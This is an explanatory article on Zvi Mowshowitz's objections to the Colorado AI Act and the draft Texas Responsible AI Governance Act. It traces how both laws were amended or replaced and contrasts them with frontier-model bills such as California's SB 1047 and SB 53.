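# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Colorado and Texas AI bills against algorithmic discrimination

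## Mowshowitz, the Colorado law and how use-based bills work

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has carried a long weekly roundup of AI news since early 2023. Before that he played the card game *Magic: The Gathering* professionally and worked as a trader. He reads bills in full and comments on them clause by clause, in posts sometimes labelled "RTFB" ("read the bill", with an expletive). He thinks that AI systems more capable than humans may kill everyone, and he wants governments to take that danger seriously, but he opposes a large class of state AI bills. The main examples are the Colorado AI Act of 2024 and the first draft of a similar Texas bill.

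The Colorado and Texas bills are use-based, meaning they place duties on AI according to what people use it for, such as hiring, lending or housing. They can cover a small scoring model as easily as the largest chatbot. A frontier-model bill, such as California's SB 1047 of 2024, places duties only on developers of the most capable and expensive models, usually above a threshold of computing power, cost or revenue.

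### What the Colorado act covered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, better known as the Colorado AI Act, is the model of a use-based bill. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and its requirements were to take effect on February 1, 2026.

Most of those duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which the act defines as those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. The term does not refer to catastrophic risk. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on what terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could change the outcome, so the act can still cover a system when a human makes the final choice.

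The act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks. It also lists technologies that are not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and video games, but each loses its exemption if it becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list therefore has little effect, because a spreadsheet that was not a substantial factor in such a decision would not be high-risk anyway.

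The law targets algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. "Impact" includes disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The definition excludes a company's tests of its own system for bias and the use of a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

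The act requires both developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use it in their business, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that meets the act's more specific requirements is presumed to have taken reasonable care, though this presumption can be rebutted.

### One employer's path through the act

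Suppose a Denver warehouse company with 400 employees buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiters read only the highest-scoring ones. The software is high-risk even though the recruiters choose whom to hire, because a low score can keep an applicant from getting the job.

The software's vendor is the developer. It must give the warehouse company:

- a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
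- a summary of the training data and an account of how the vendor checked that data for bias
- the software's known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- an explanation of how the vendor tested the software and what it did to reduce those risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it
- whatever else the company needs for its own impact assessment.

On its website the vendor must summarize the high-risk systems it sells and how it manages their risks. It may withhold trade secrets.

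The warehouse company, as the deployer, has more duties. It needs a risk management program that sets out the principles, processes and staff it uses to find and reduce discrimination. The program is judged against the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or a comparable standard, taking into account the company's size and the sensitivity of its data.

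The company must also write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the scoring tool's purpose and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps against it, the tool's input data and output scores, the performance measures, and the monitoring after launch. The company must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stops using the tool. In a separate yearly review, it must check that the tool is not causing discrimination. It must also describe on its website the high-risk systems it uses and the information it collects.

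The company must tell applicants before the decision that an AI system will play a part in it and what the system is for. If it rejects an applicant who scored 31, it must give that person the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the score contributed, what types of data the software processed and where the data came from. The applicant can correct wrong personal data, such as a misread employment date, and can appeal. The appeal must allow human review if that is technically feasible.

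If the company discovers that the tool has discriminated, for example by scoring older applicants lower, it has 90 days to notify the state attorney general. The vendor has 90 days from its own discovery, or from a credible report by a customer, to warn the attorney general and all known deployers. The attorney general can also demand the company's risk policy, impact assessments and records.

A firm with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met some further conditions. It would still owe applicants reasonable care, notices and appeals. Insurers and some banks would count as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules from their own regulators.

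Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the rejected applicant cannot sue under it over a missing notice or a careless impact assessment. The applicant can still sue under older discrimination laws. Each violation is an unfair trade practice, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's general consumer protection statute. A company has a defense if it found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise follows a recognized risk framework.

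### The case for the act, and the governor's doubts

The main sponsors were Senator Robert Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone. According to *Colorado’s SB24-205*, a set of July 2024 slides from the New Mexico Legislature, their approach makes the businesses behind AI products responsible for checking them for discrimination and disclosing the risks. This makes sense in the hiring example because, although discrimination was already illegal, an applicant who does not know that software produced a score has no way to suspect it, and the vendor and the employer hold all the evidence.

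A sponsor of the act's later replacement made a similar case in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The sponsor argued that people who lose a job, a home or health care to automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and to have mistakes corrected.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and civil rights, defended the testing duties as well as the notices. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments among the act's important safety requirements. It does not estimate how much discrimination they would have prevented, and there is no enforcement record to base an estimate on because the act never took effect.

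When Polis signed the bill, he said in his signing statement that he worried about the burden on a young industry and a patchwork of differing state laws, and he asked legislators to revise the act before it took effect. He also objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. That objection is only partly right. US employment law has covered unintended disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and the Colorado act covers only impact that is "unlawful". The duty to search for such effects in advance and report them to the state was newer. EPIC notes that Polis later supported Republican efforts in Congress to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

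### Delay, lawsuit and a halt to enforcement

Legislators tried to amend the act in their 2025 session and failed. Polis then called a special session for August 2025, in part to reconsider the law, but the only change legislators made to it was to delay its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court in Colorado to block the act. xAI claimed that the law "severely burdens" AI, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), and that it violates the First Amendment and the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, a few months after the president ordered it to challenge state AI laws.

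In a joint filing with xAI, the office of Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed not to write rules or enforce the act until the legislative session was over and any resulting rulemaking was complete. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), a law firm's analysis, pointed out that rulemaking had not begun, so enforcement was realistically well past June 30 however the lawsuit went.

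The *Minute Order* (2026) that the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado issued on April 27 made the undertaking binding. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, the attorney general may not enforce the act against any violation or open an investigation into one. The order also covers any law that replaced or amended the act in the same session.

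Lawyers have read the order's scope differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, whereas the law firm Baker McKenzie describes a bar on any investigations under the act. Baker McKenzie's reading fits the text better, since nothing in the order limits the halt to xAI.

### What the 2026 replacement kept

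In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act's provisions with a narrower set. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis also signed, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" systems. The technology is covered if it materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a minor factor and affects the result.

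| Matter | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, data, limits, bias testing and mitigation | Uses, data categories, known limits, instructions |
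| Notice before the decision | To each person directly, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role, data and sources | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of system and data on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
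| Private right of action | None | None |

The warehouse company would no longer have to do most of the internal work. A clear notice on its careers page would satisfy the first duty to applicants. The person who scored 31 would get a plain-language account of the software's role, a way to correct errors, and the chance to request a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the rejection and does not simply default to the score. The company must keep records for at least three years after each decision. If it breaks the rules, the attorney general must first give it 60 days to fix the violation where possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

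Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's existing laws, and the new act confirms that both developers and deployers can be sued under them. It divides fault between them according to each one's part in the violation, and voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. The act largely replaces paperwork meant to prevent discrimination with liability after the fact, and its notices may help people discover that they have a claim.

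The new law narrows the old one's scope by dropping legal services from the list of fields and largely exempting health-care providers, except in their own hiring. But it also broadens the scope by removing the exemption for small firms. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the duties apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

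Supporters and critics agree that the change reduces businesses' duties. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, written for the law firm's business clients, welcomes a "business-friendly framework" that relies on consumer notice instead of burdensome governance. EPIC considers the removal of those duties a loss to the public and adds that many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt even from the duties that remain.

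### The rules and the lawsuit at the end of 2026

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser's department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The legislature had given the department $46,190 and two-fifths of a staff position for its work under the act.

Business groups asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Weiser's department had said only that it would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw replied that this statement was not binding and did not define its key words, and also criticized the department for not publishing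 an estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups also raised conflicts with existing laws. EPIC and two other consumer groups pressed for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

On November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the date by which companies must comply. The lawsuit is on hold until the rules are final. EPIC expects the repeal to make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because the new law omits many of the provisions that xAI challenged. However, the April order allows xAI to amend its complaint and continue. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI will have until January 29, 2027 to file its motion. Unless the court changes its order, Colorado's law will then be in force for some weeks, perhaps months, while the attorney general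 cannot act on violations.

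## His objections to the original Texas draft, and how far they apply to Colorado

Mowshowitz wrote far more about the Texas bill than about the Colorado law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, released a draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) on October 28, 2024. He had collected industry comments for nearly a year and modeled the draft on the Colorado act and the European Union's AI Act, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024). Within days, Mowshowitz published a long criticism of the draft in *AI #88: Thanks for the Memos*, one of his weekly roundups.

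Mowshowitz did not read the full draft because, he wrote, there were too many draft bills and their details tend to change. Instead, he questioned Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, and looked up the wording of key provisions. He thought other opponents' warnings were "needlessly hysterical", but still concluded that the draft's approach would be worse than passing no AI bills.

Some of his objections follow closely from the text, but others rest on Claude's summary of it, which was incomplete or wrong in places.

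### The list of high-risk uses

Capriglione's draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, used the same basic structure as Colorado's law. It covered decisions in the same eight fields and added criminal cases, electricity, food, transportation, water, elections, and surveillance or monitoring. Mowshowitz remarked on how much of life regulators consider "high risk".

The Texas draft also set a lower threshold than Colorado's for treating a system as high-risk. An AI output only had to be a "contributing factor" in a decision, meaning one "intended to be considered", alone or with other criteria, even if it could not change the outcome. The draft covered decisions that significantly affect the cost of food, so a supermarket chain that used AI to help price bread might have been running a high-risk system.

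The draft's definition of an AI system also made it narrower than Mowshowitz suggested. The definition required a system to be capable of "learning and adapting behavior" by analyzing the effects of its earlier actions. Read strictly, that leaves out a scoring model that stays fixed after training. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who criticized the same draft in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, thought the definition could cover either very few AI systems or basic operations in Microsoft Excel.

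The draft also exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them. Ball put the cutoff very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue, though it varies by industry. Mowshowitz argued that the bill would favor the biggest companies but did not mention this exemption. It would have protected the smallest firms from the burden he described, but a mid-sized company would still have had the same duties as Google, with far fewer lawyers to handle them.

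### Emotion recognition and categorization

The draft banned some uses of AI. According to Claude's summary, most of these bans applied only to uses that were unlawful or lacked consent, which Mowshowitz welcomed. But he expected people to click through endless consent forms, as they do on European websites.

His main objection was to the ban on recognizing emotions without consent. He pointed out that a language model responds differently to an angry customer than to a happy one, even if nobody designed it to detect anger. He guessed that the drafters meant software built to label people's emotions, and said that if so, they needed to specify that.

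The clause supports him, since it banned any system that "infers, or is capable of inferring," a person's emotions without that person's express consent, "regardless of the intended use or purpose". A chatbot's developer cannot get consent from everyone whose feelings the chatbot might infer, including people whom users write about. Ball came to the same conclusion, writing that the draft seemed to accidentally ban GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

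Mowshowitz's objection to the ban on categorization was weaker. Claude's summary had described a ban on categorizing people by sensitive attributes without their consent, and he asked what an AI should do when a user's pronoun reveals the user's sex. But the clause covered only inferences from biometric identifiers, a limit the summary omitted, so a typed pronoun would not have mattered. The summary also mentioned consent, but this particular ban had no exception for consent and was in that respect stricter than Mowshowitz believed.

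Ball imagined a better example, in which he speaks to GPT-4o and it infers from his voice that he is a man. Even this example depends on whether a voice recording is a biometric identifier. Ball relied on a federal policy statement that treats it as one, but Texas's existing biometrics law lists voiceprints and does not mention ordinary recordings.

### When a prompt becomes a "substantial modification"

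The draft required companies to redo their paperwork after any "intentional and substantial modification" of a high-risk system. It defined this as a deliberate change, however small, that results in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Mowshowitz called the definition "crazy pills" because anyone can easily make such a change. He thought that even a new custom instruction might count, and Claude told him that "Explain things simply" could qualify.

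He reasoned that any change to a language model's instructions slightly alters all its answers, and some of those alterations may affect one group more than another. The definition required only a foreseeable risk of discrimination, so a change could meet the definition even if no one had been harmed.

There are reasons to doubt that a prompt would count. The new risk had to be one of *unlawful* discrimination, and a request for simpler language seems unlikely to create one in most settings. The deadline for a new assessment also ran from the day the modification "is made available", which sounds more like the release of a new version than an employee typing an instruction.

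Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the bill, if enforced as written, seemed to outlaw all practical use of AI. Claude agreed when he asked it whether this was so, but the question was leading, so the agreement adds little evidence. The definition of a modification can't support the claim by itself, because meeting it only triggers paperwork. The emotion clause comes much closer to a ban.

He then qualified the claim, writing that courts do not usually apply a law literally when the result is absurd, and that officials would presumably ignore the strictest reading or impose some reasonable standard. But he did not want to rely on this, because he believed disparate-impact lawsuits had already changed large parts of American life in ways no legislator intended.

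The original Texas draft gave courts conflicting guidance on how to interpret it. One clause required them to interpret the chapter broadly to protect people from the risks of AI, while another barred them from reading it as imposing any requirement that harms a person's rights or freedoms. Mowshowitz discussed neither clause.

### How many assessments a company would owe

The original Texas draft required companies that deployed high-risk systems to write an impact assessment twice a year and within 90 days of each substantial modification. Mowshowitz objected that these duties would apply separately to every high-risk use, instead of once to the developer of the underlying model.

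A hypothetical company buys three high-risk systems, one each for hiring, scheduling and customer credit, and makes ten changes a year. If every change affects all three systems and requires its own assessments, the company must complete 3 × (2 + 10) = 36 assessments a year. If none of the changes counts as substantial, it must complete 3 × 2 = 6.

The formula gives the extremes under a simple reading of the draft, but other clauses could lower the total. One assessment could cover a "comparable set" of systems. The company also had 90 days to respond to a change, so one assessment could arguably cover all the changes made in that time.

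| Reading of the draft | Assessments a year |
|---|---|
| Every change counts, affects all three systems and needs its own assessments | 36 |
| Every change counts, but each affects only one system | 16 |
| Every change counts, but the company assesses each system about every 90 days to cover them all | about 12 |
| No change counts | 6 |
| No change counts, and the three systems are similar enough to share an assessment | 2 |

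The draft exempted developers who were also the deployers, so a company that built its own systems and did not supply them to other firms owed no impact assessments.

The burden therefore depended heavily on interpretation, as Mowshowitz acknowledged when he wrote that it ranged from "large to completely absurd". He also wondered whether companies could have an AI system write the assessments. That would cut the cost, but companies might then not think about their own systems, which the assessments were meant to make them do.

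Defenders of impact assessments argue that the assessments find problems early. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in its commentary on the Colorado act that such rules put a "proactive duty" on companies to find and solve problems. Otherwise a company can wait until someone complains. This is a good reason to require an assessment before a hiring tool goes into use or after a major change to it, but it does not justify a definition of "substantial" that might include trivial changes.

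### The comparison with environmental review

Mowshowitz wrote that the bill could become "the NEPA of AI", a comparison he credited to Ball. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Its critics blame the studies, and the lawsuits over them, for years of delay. Mowshowitz argued that a law meant to protect the environment has ended up blocking green energy, and that a law meant to make AI fairer could likewise block its benefits.

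The phrase "NEPA for AI" was already in use by May 2024, when Mowshowitz reported in *AI #65: I Spy With My AI* that Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used it for proposals to mandate algorithmic audits and impact assessments.

The analogy fits the volume of paperwork better than the delays. An agency must finish its environmental review before a project can start, and opponents can sue to stop the project if they think the review was inadequate. Under the Texas draft, a company needed no approval to deploy a system. It kept its assessments in its own files, and private citizens could not sue over a bad one. Ball himself described companies writing these reports "mostly to themselves" and leaving them in a drawer. That could waste a lot of money, but it would rarely delay a product the way environmental review delays a power line.

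### Who could sue, and for what

Mowshowitz was wrong about private lawsuits. He wrote that the draft "gives everyone a private right of action", and that a company might have to redo its assessments after an instruction changed because "enforcement is via private lawsuit, so who knows". The draft allowed private suits only over prohibited uses, a limit included in the summary by Claude that he quoted in the same post. Only the attorney general could enforce the paperwork requirements, and only after giving the company 30 days' notice. If the company fixed the violation in that time and documented the fix, the attorney general could not sue.

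He also expected people who dislike AI to sue for "quick cash". The draft let consumers win a court order, a declaration of their rights and their legal fees, but not damages. The fees might still have made such cases worthwhile for lawyers.

His worry is more convincing if limited to the bans. Consumers could sue under the emotion recognition clause, which arguably covered every capable chatbot. They could generally bring these suits even if another court had blocked the attorney general from enforcing the law.

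EFF sees private lawsuits as a strength and wanted Colorado to add them, because no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. Mowshowitz partly agreed, writing that such suits can be highly effective but can also deter companies from offering useful products.

The draft set fines of $5,000 to $10,000 for ordinary violations that a company failed to fix, and $40,000 to $100,000 for prohibited uses. Claude's summary gave these as a single range of $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. A company that kept operating without complying could also owe up to $20,000 a day. Mowshowitz noted that the total would depend on what counted as one violation. The fines would be ruinous if each query to a chatbot counted, but might be too small to deter a large company if few things did. The draft did not settle this, though the chance to fix ordinary violations made an enormous fine for missing paperwork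 unlikely.

### The AI Council and the exemptions

The draft created an eight-member Artificial Intelligence Council, attached to the governor's office. The council was supposed to be advisory, but one of its purposes was to ensure that AI development in Texas is "safe, ethical, and in the public interest". Mowshowitz said this would let the council intervene wherever it liked. The council could also adopt rules "necessary to administer its duties", including standards for ethical AI development and deployment.

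Ball claimed that these rules would have the force of law and let one agency regulate nearly everything about AI. Mowshowitz said only that the council might be able to make policy in practice, which fits the draft better. The council could not fine anyone, and its rules came under a different chapter from the one the attorney general could enforce, which covered high-risk systems and banned uses. Still, a court might have looked to the council's standards when deciding whether a company had used reasonable care.

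Mowshowitz also thought the exemptions were badly designed. The draft exempted technology that communicates "solely" in natural language to provide information, recommendations and answers. He doubted that this covered Claude or GPT-4, which also write code and do creative work. As with Colorado's list, the exemption did not apply if someone used the technology for a consequential decision.

Mowshowitz and Ball read the exemption for open-source developers differently. To qualify, developers had to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the model as a high-risk system "without substantial modifications". Mowshowitz thought that developers who released a powerful model freely would probably escape responsibility. Ball was not sure that any open model would qualify.

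The disagreement depends on what counts as a modification. An employer can use an open model to rank job applicants just by writing a prompt. If that prompt is a substantial modification, the developer may be exempt, as Mowshowitz thought. Otherwise, the model can do high-risk work unmodified and the exemption fails. His reading of this clause thus relies on the same literal interpretation that he expected courts to avoid.

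### From the draft to HB 149

Capriglione described the draft as an effort to combine innovation with fundamental rights and ethical use. Pluribus News reported that he had taken input from more than 300 industry experts and others and invited further comments. This defends the bill's aims and the way he wrote it but does not answer the objections to particular clauses.

The bill filed as HB 1709 on December 23, 2024 kept most of what Mowshowitz disliked. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists impact assessments, consumer disclosures and banned uses among the bill's provisions. The law firm Orrick, in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), noted that the bill kept a narrow private right of action and would be the most expansive state regulation of AI if it passed. The maximum fines had doubled, to $200,000 per violation and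 $40,000 a day, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The bill changed substantially on March 14, 2025, when Capriglione filed a new version as HB 149, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed the final bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It dropped all the duties for high-risk uses, but it still bars companies from developing or deploying AI in order to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material, among other things.

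| His objection | October 2024 draft | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Too many high-risk uses | Fifteen fields | No high-risk category |
| Emotion recognition | Banned without express consent | No such ban |
| Disparate impact | Unlawful impact counted, whatever the intent | Intent required; disparate impact alone does not prove it |
| Repeated assessments | Twice a year and after each substantial modification | None |
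| Private lawsuits | Over prohibited uses | None |
| Fines per violation | Up to $100,000 | Up to $200,000 |
| AI Council | Could adopt standards for AI development | Cannot issue binding rules |

The final law removed nearly everything he had criticized except the fines. There is no evidence that he influenced these changes. Ball and others had also criticized the bill, and Capriglione had been asking for comments since October. Capriglione said in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, while Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from the misuse of AI.

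### What he wrote about Colorado

In May 2024, Mowshowitz discussed the Colorado act in a few sentences of *AI #65*, in a section on bills he considered bad ideas. A week earlier, he had written in *AI #64: Feel the Mundane Utility* that regulating AI use by use is "very plausibly worse than nothing", but he was discussing the European Union.

Ball had criticized the Colorado act for its ambiguous wording. Mowshowitz was more concerned about what the act was trying to do, especially its proactive requirements, and called some of it "kind of insane". He objected that companies would have to tell people about AI's role in "every meaningful decision ever". He also thought the act dealt with the kind of harm that society can correct as it appears. But he liked the rule that AI systems must identify themselves, suspected that the state could never fully enforce the bad parts, and added that it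 was "only Colorado".

He also complained that the requirements applied to companies of every size, but the act partially exempted small firms.

He made his later criticisms about Texas, but some also apply to Colorado's 2024 act. The one about modifications applies best, because Colorado defined a substantial modification in the same words, with an exception for changes that a system makes through learning the company has planned for. Colorado required assessments once a year, while the Texas draft required them twice. The hypothetical company with three systems and ten changes to each would have needed 3 assessments a year in Colorado and 6 in Texas if none of the changes counted as substantial, or 33 and 36 if all of them did.

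His objections to bans and private lawsuits do not apply to Colorado's act, which banned no uses of AI and left enforcement entirely to the attorney general, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*. Colorado also did not create a body like the Texas council, and its list of high-risk fields was about half as long as the Texas list.

Colorado's 2026 replacement law dropped most of the proactive requirements Mowshowitz disliked but kept the notices in a lighter form. His complaint about company size applies more to the new law than it did to the old one.

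## Why he expects little safety from such bills and prefers rules for frontier models

Better drafting could have met many of the objections to the Texas bill, such as that it defines a modification too loosely. But Mowshowitz also thinks use-based bills regulate the wrong people at the wrong time, which no redrafting would fix. He argued this at length in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected a frontier-model bill in September 2024 and said he preferred rules based on how people use AI.

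### Where the danger arises

People can use a capable general model for almost any task, so a law that lists risky tasks does not limit what the model can do. After the developer releases the model, the state can punish forbidden uses, but terrorists, hackers and hostile governments will ignore the threat of punishment. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model. A system smarter than people might also act on its own, in which case rules for its users would not restrain it.

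Mowshowitz concluded that the dangerous step is creating an advanced AI system, and that only its developer can hope to prevent a disaster without "massive intrusions into everything". A use-based bill imposes almost no duties on the developer and instead regulates the company that later uses the model to screen tenants or teach algebra. He thinks such a bill would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if it did so much economic damage that companies stopped building advanced AI.

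All of this assumes that future models could cause a catastrophe. Someone who doubts that has less reason to support regulating developers, but may still accept his complaint about the cost of use-based bills.

Others accept that people could misuse AI to cause great harm but would put the safeguards elsewhere. In *AI #88*, Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Timothy Lee, who wanted to "lock down the physical world" by regulating laboratories that synthesize viruses and auditing the safety of power plants. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be wise. But he expected that if dangerous models were freely available, governments would need increasingly harsh measures, including surveillance, and that these would still fail against a sufficiently capable AI. Lee's proposal is a serious alternative to frontier-model rules, but it gives little support to bills like Colorado's, because rules on hiring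 and lending don't protect power plants.

Newsom objected that small, specialized models might become as dangerous as the largest ones. Mowshowitz did not believe this was the governor's real reason for the veto, but it is a fair point about thresholds. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a process called distillation, and give it much of the large model's ability for far less money. Lawmakers can cover such models without regulating every use of AI. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, for example, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make.

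### The reward for giving up control

Mowshowitz also thought the Texas draft would make the danger worse, because it seemed to exempt companies that released powerful open-source models while burdening anyone who used those models for something helpful.

He called this the "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics", a half-joking name for the habit of blaming people who get involved with a problem but not those who stay out of it. If the law holds developers responsible only for what they control, they benefit from giving up control.

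The exemption probably created only a weak incentive. It removed only the draft's own duties, which mostly concerned discrimination and banned uses, and few companies would give away a model that cost $100 million to train just to avoid those. The developer would also have remained liable for negligence. Earlier that year, Mowshowitz himself had written in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company would probably lose in court if its carelessness in releasing a model led to a disaster, whether the model was open or closed.

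By contrast, SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which Mowshowitz described as a special exemption for open models. But a developer that published a model's weights would have stayed responsible for any version that someone else spent less than $10 million modifying.

### The AI tutor

Mowshowitz borrowed an example from the writer Pieter Garicano about the European Union's AI Act to show who bears the burden of use-based rules. In the example, a start-up that has built an AI tutor must meet a list of requirements before selling it in the EU. It must set up systems for managing risk and quality, check its training data, write technical documentation, and secure the tutor against attack. It must also build in automatic logs, human oversight and a stop button, assess whether the tutor complies with the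 act, and register it in an EU database. It must keep its records for ten years.

Mowshowitz thought it absurd to call an AI tutor "high risk" when the real risk lay in creating the frontier model underneath it. He argued that once that model exists, many of these requirements make no sense for a tutor.

The act is milder than Garicano's list in some respects:

- A tutor counts as high-risk if its maker intends it to evaluate students' learning, for example to choose their next lesson. One that only answers questions may not count.
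- The maker of an educational system can assess its compliance itself, without the outside certificate that Garicano described.
- The separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights is a duty of certain deployers, such as public schools, and not of the start-up.
- Garicano gave the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. For small firms it is whichever is lower.

The remaining work costs about the same for a firm of any size. If compliance cost $300,000, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend 30% of its revenue on it, and a company with $1 billion would spend 0.03%. Garicano compared such rules to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a million-dollar machine, which Google can afford and a local bakery can't. Mowshowitz agreed, though he presumed someone would eventually build AI tutors anyway.

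A frontier-model bill places no requirements on a start-up that builds its tutor on another company's model. The developer of that model bears the costs, which are small compared with the cost of training. Scott Alexander, who summarized Mowshowitz's work on an early draft of SB 1047 in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, estimated that safety testing would probably add less than 1% to the cost of a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

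The EU act is an imperfect example of a use-based law because it also places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Mowshowitz acknowledged this but considered those duties light and doubted they would add much safety.

### SB 1047 and the duty of care

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety and security plan to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, for example from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer would also have had to follow the plan, publish it with sensitive parts removed, release its test results and undergo a yearly audit.

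Developers also had to take reasonable care, and a court would have considered the quality of the plan as well as whether the developer had followed it. The attorney general could ask a court to order changes before anything went wrong. If a violation caused critical harm, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million, on top of damages.

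Mowshowitz called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He welcomed some of the late amendments but thought others weakened the bill's protections. Among the largest changes, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with the looser standard of reasonable care, limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, and removed a planned state agency for frontier models.

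He thought the bill's main innovation was transparency rather than the duty of care, because people could already sue a negligent developer. If developers had to publish their plans, outsiders could criticize a bad plan before it led to harm.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and transparency

California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, relied mostly on transparency. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version as narrower than SB 1047 and noted that it set no particular standards for the safety plans. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out that SB 53 requires only transparency, whereas SB 1047 would have required specific controls, including a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

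Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights and govern their own use of their models. They must also publish a report on their models' capabilities and risks and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

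Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months but plans to test only once a year whether its models can help make biological weapons. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that this plan was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the developer complies if it publishes the plan honestly and follows it, so pressure to improve the plan has to come from critics, customers and employees.

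People disagreed about whether that is enough. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Congress acted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted a report by California's expert group warning that "transparency alone is insufficient".

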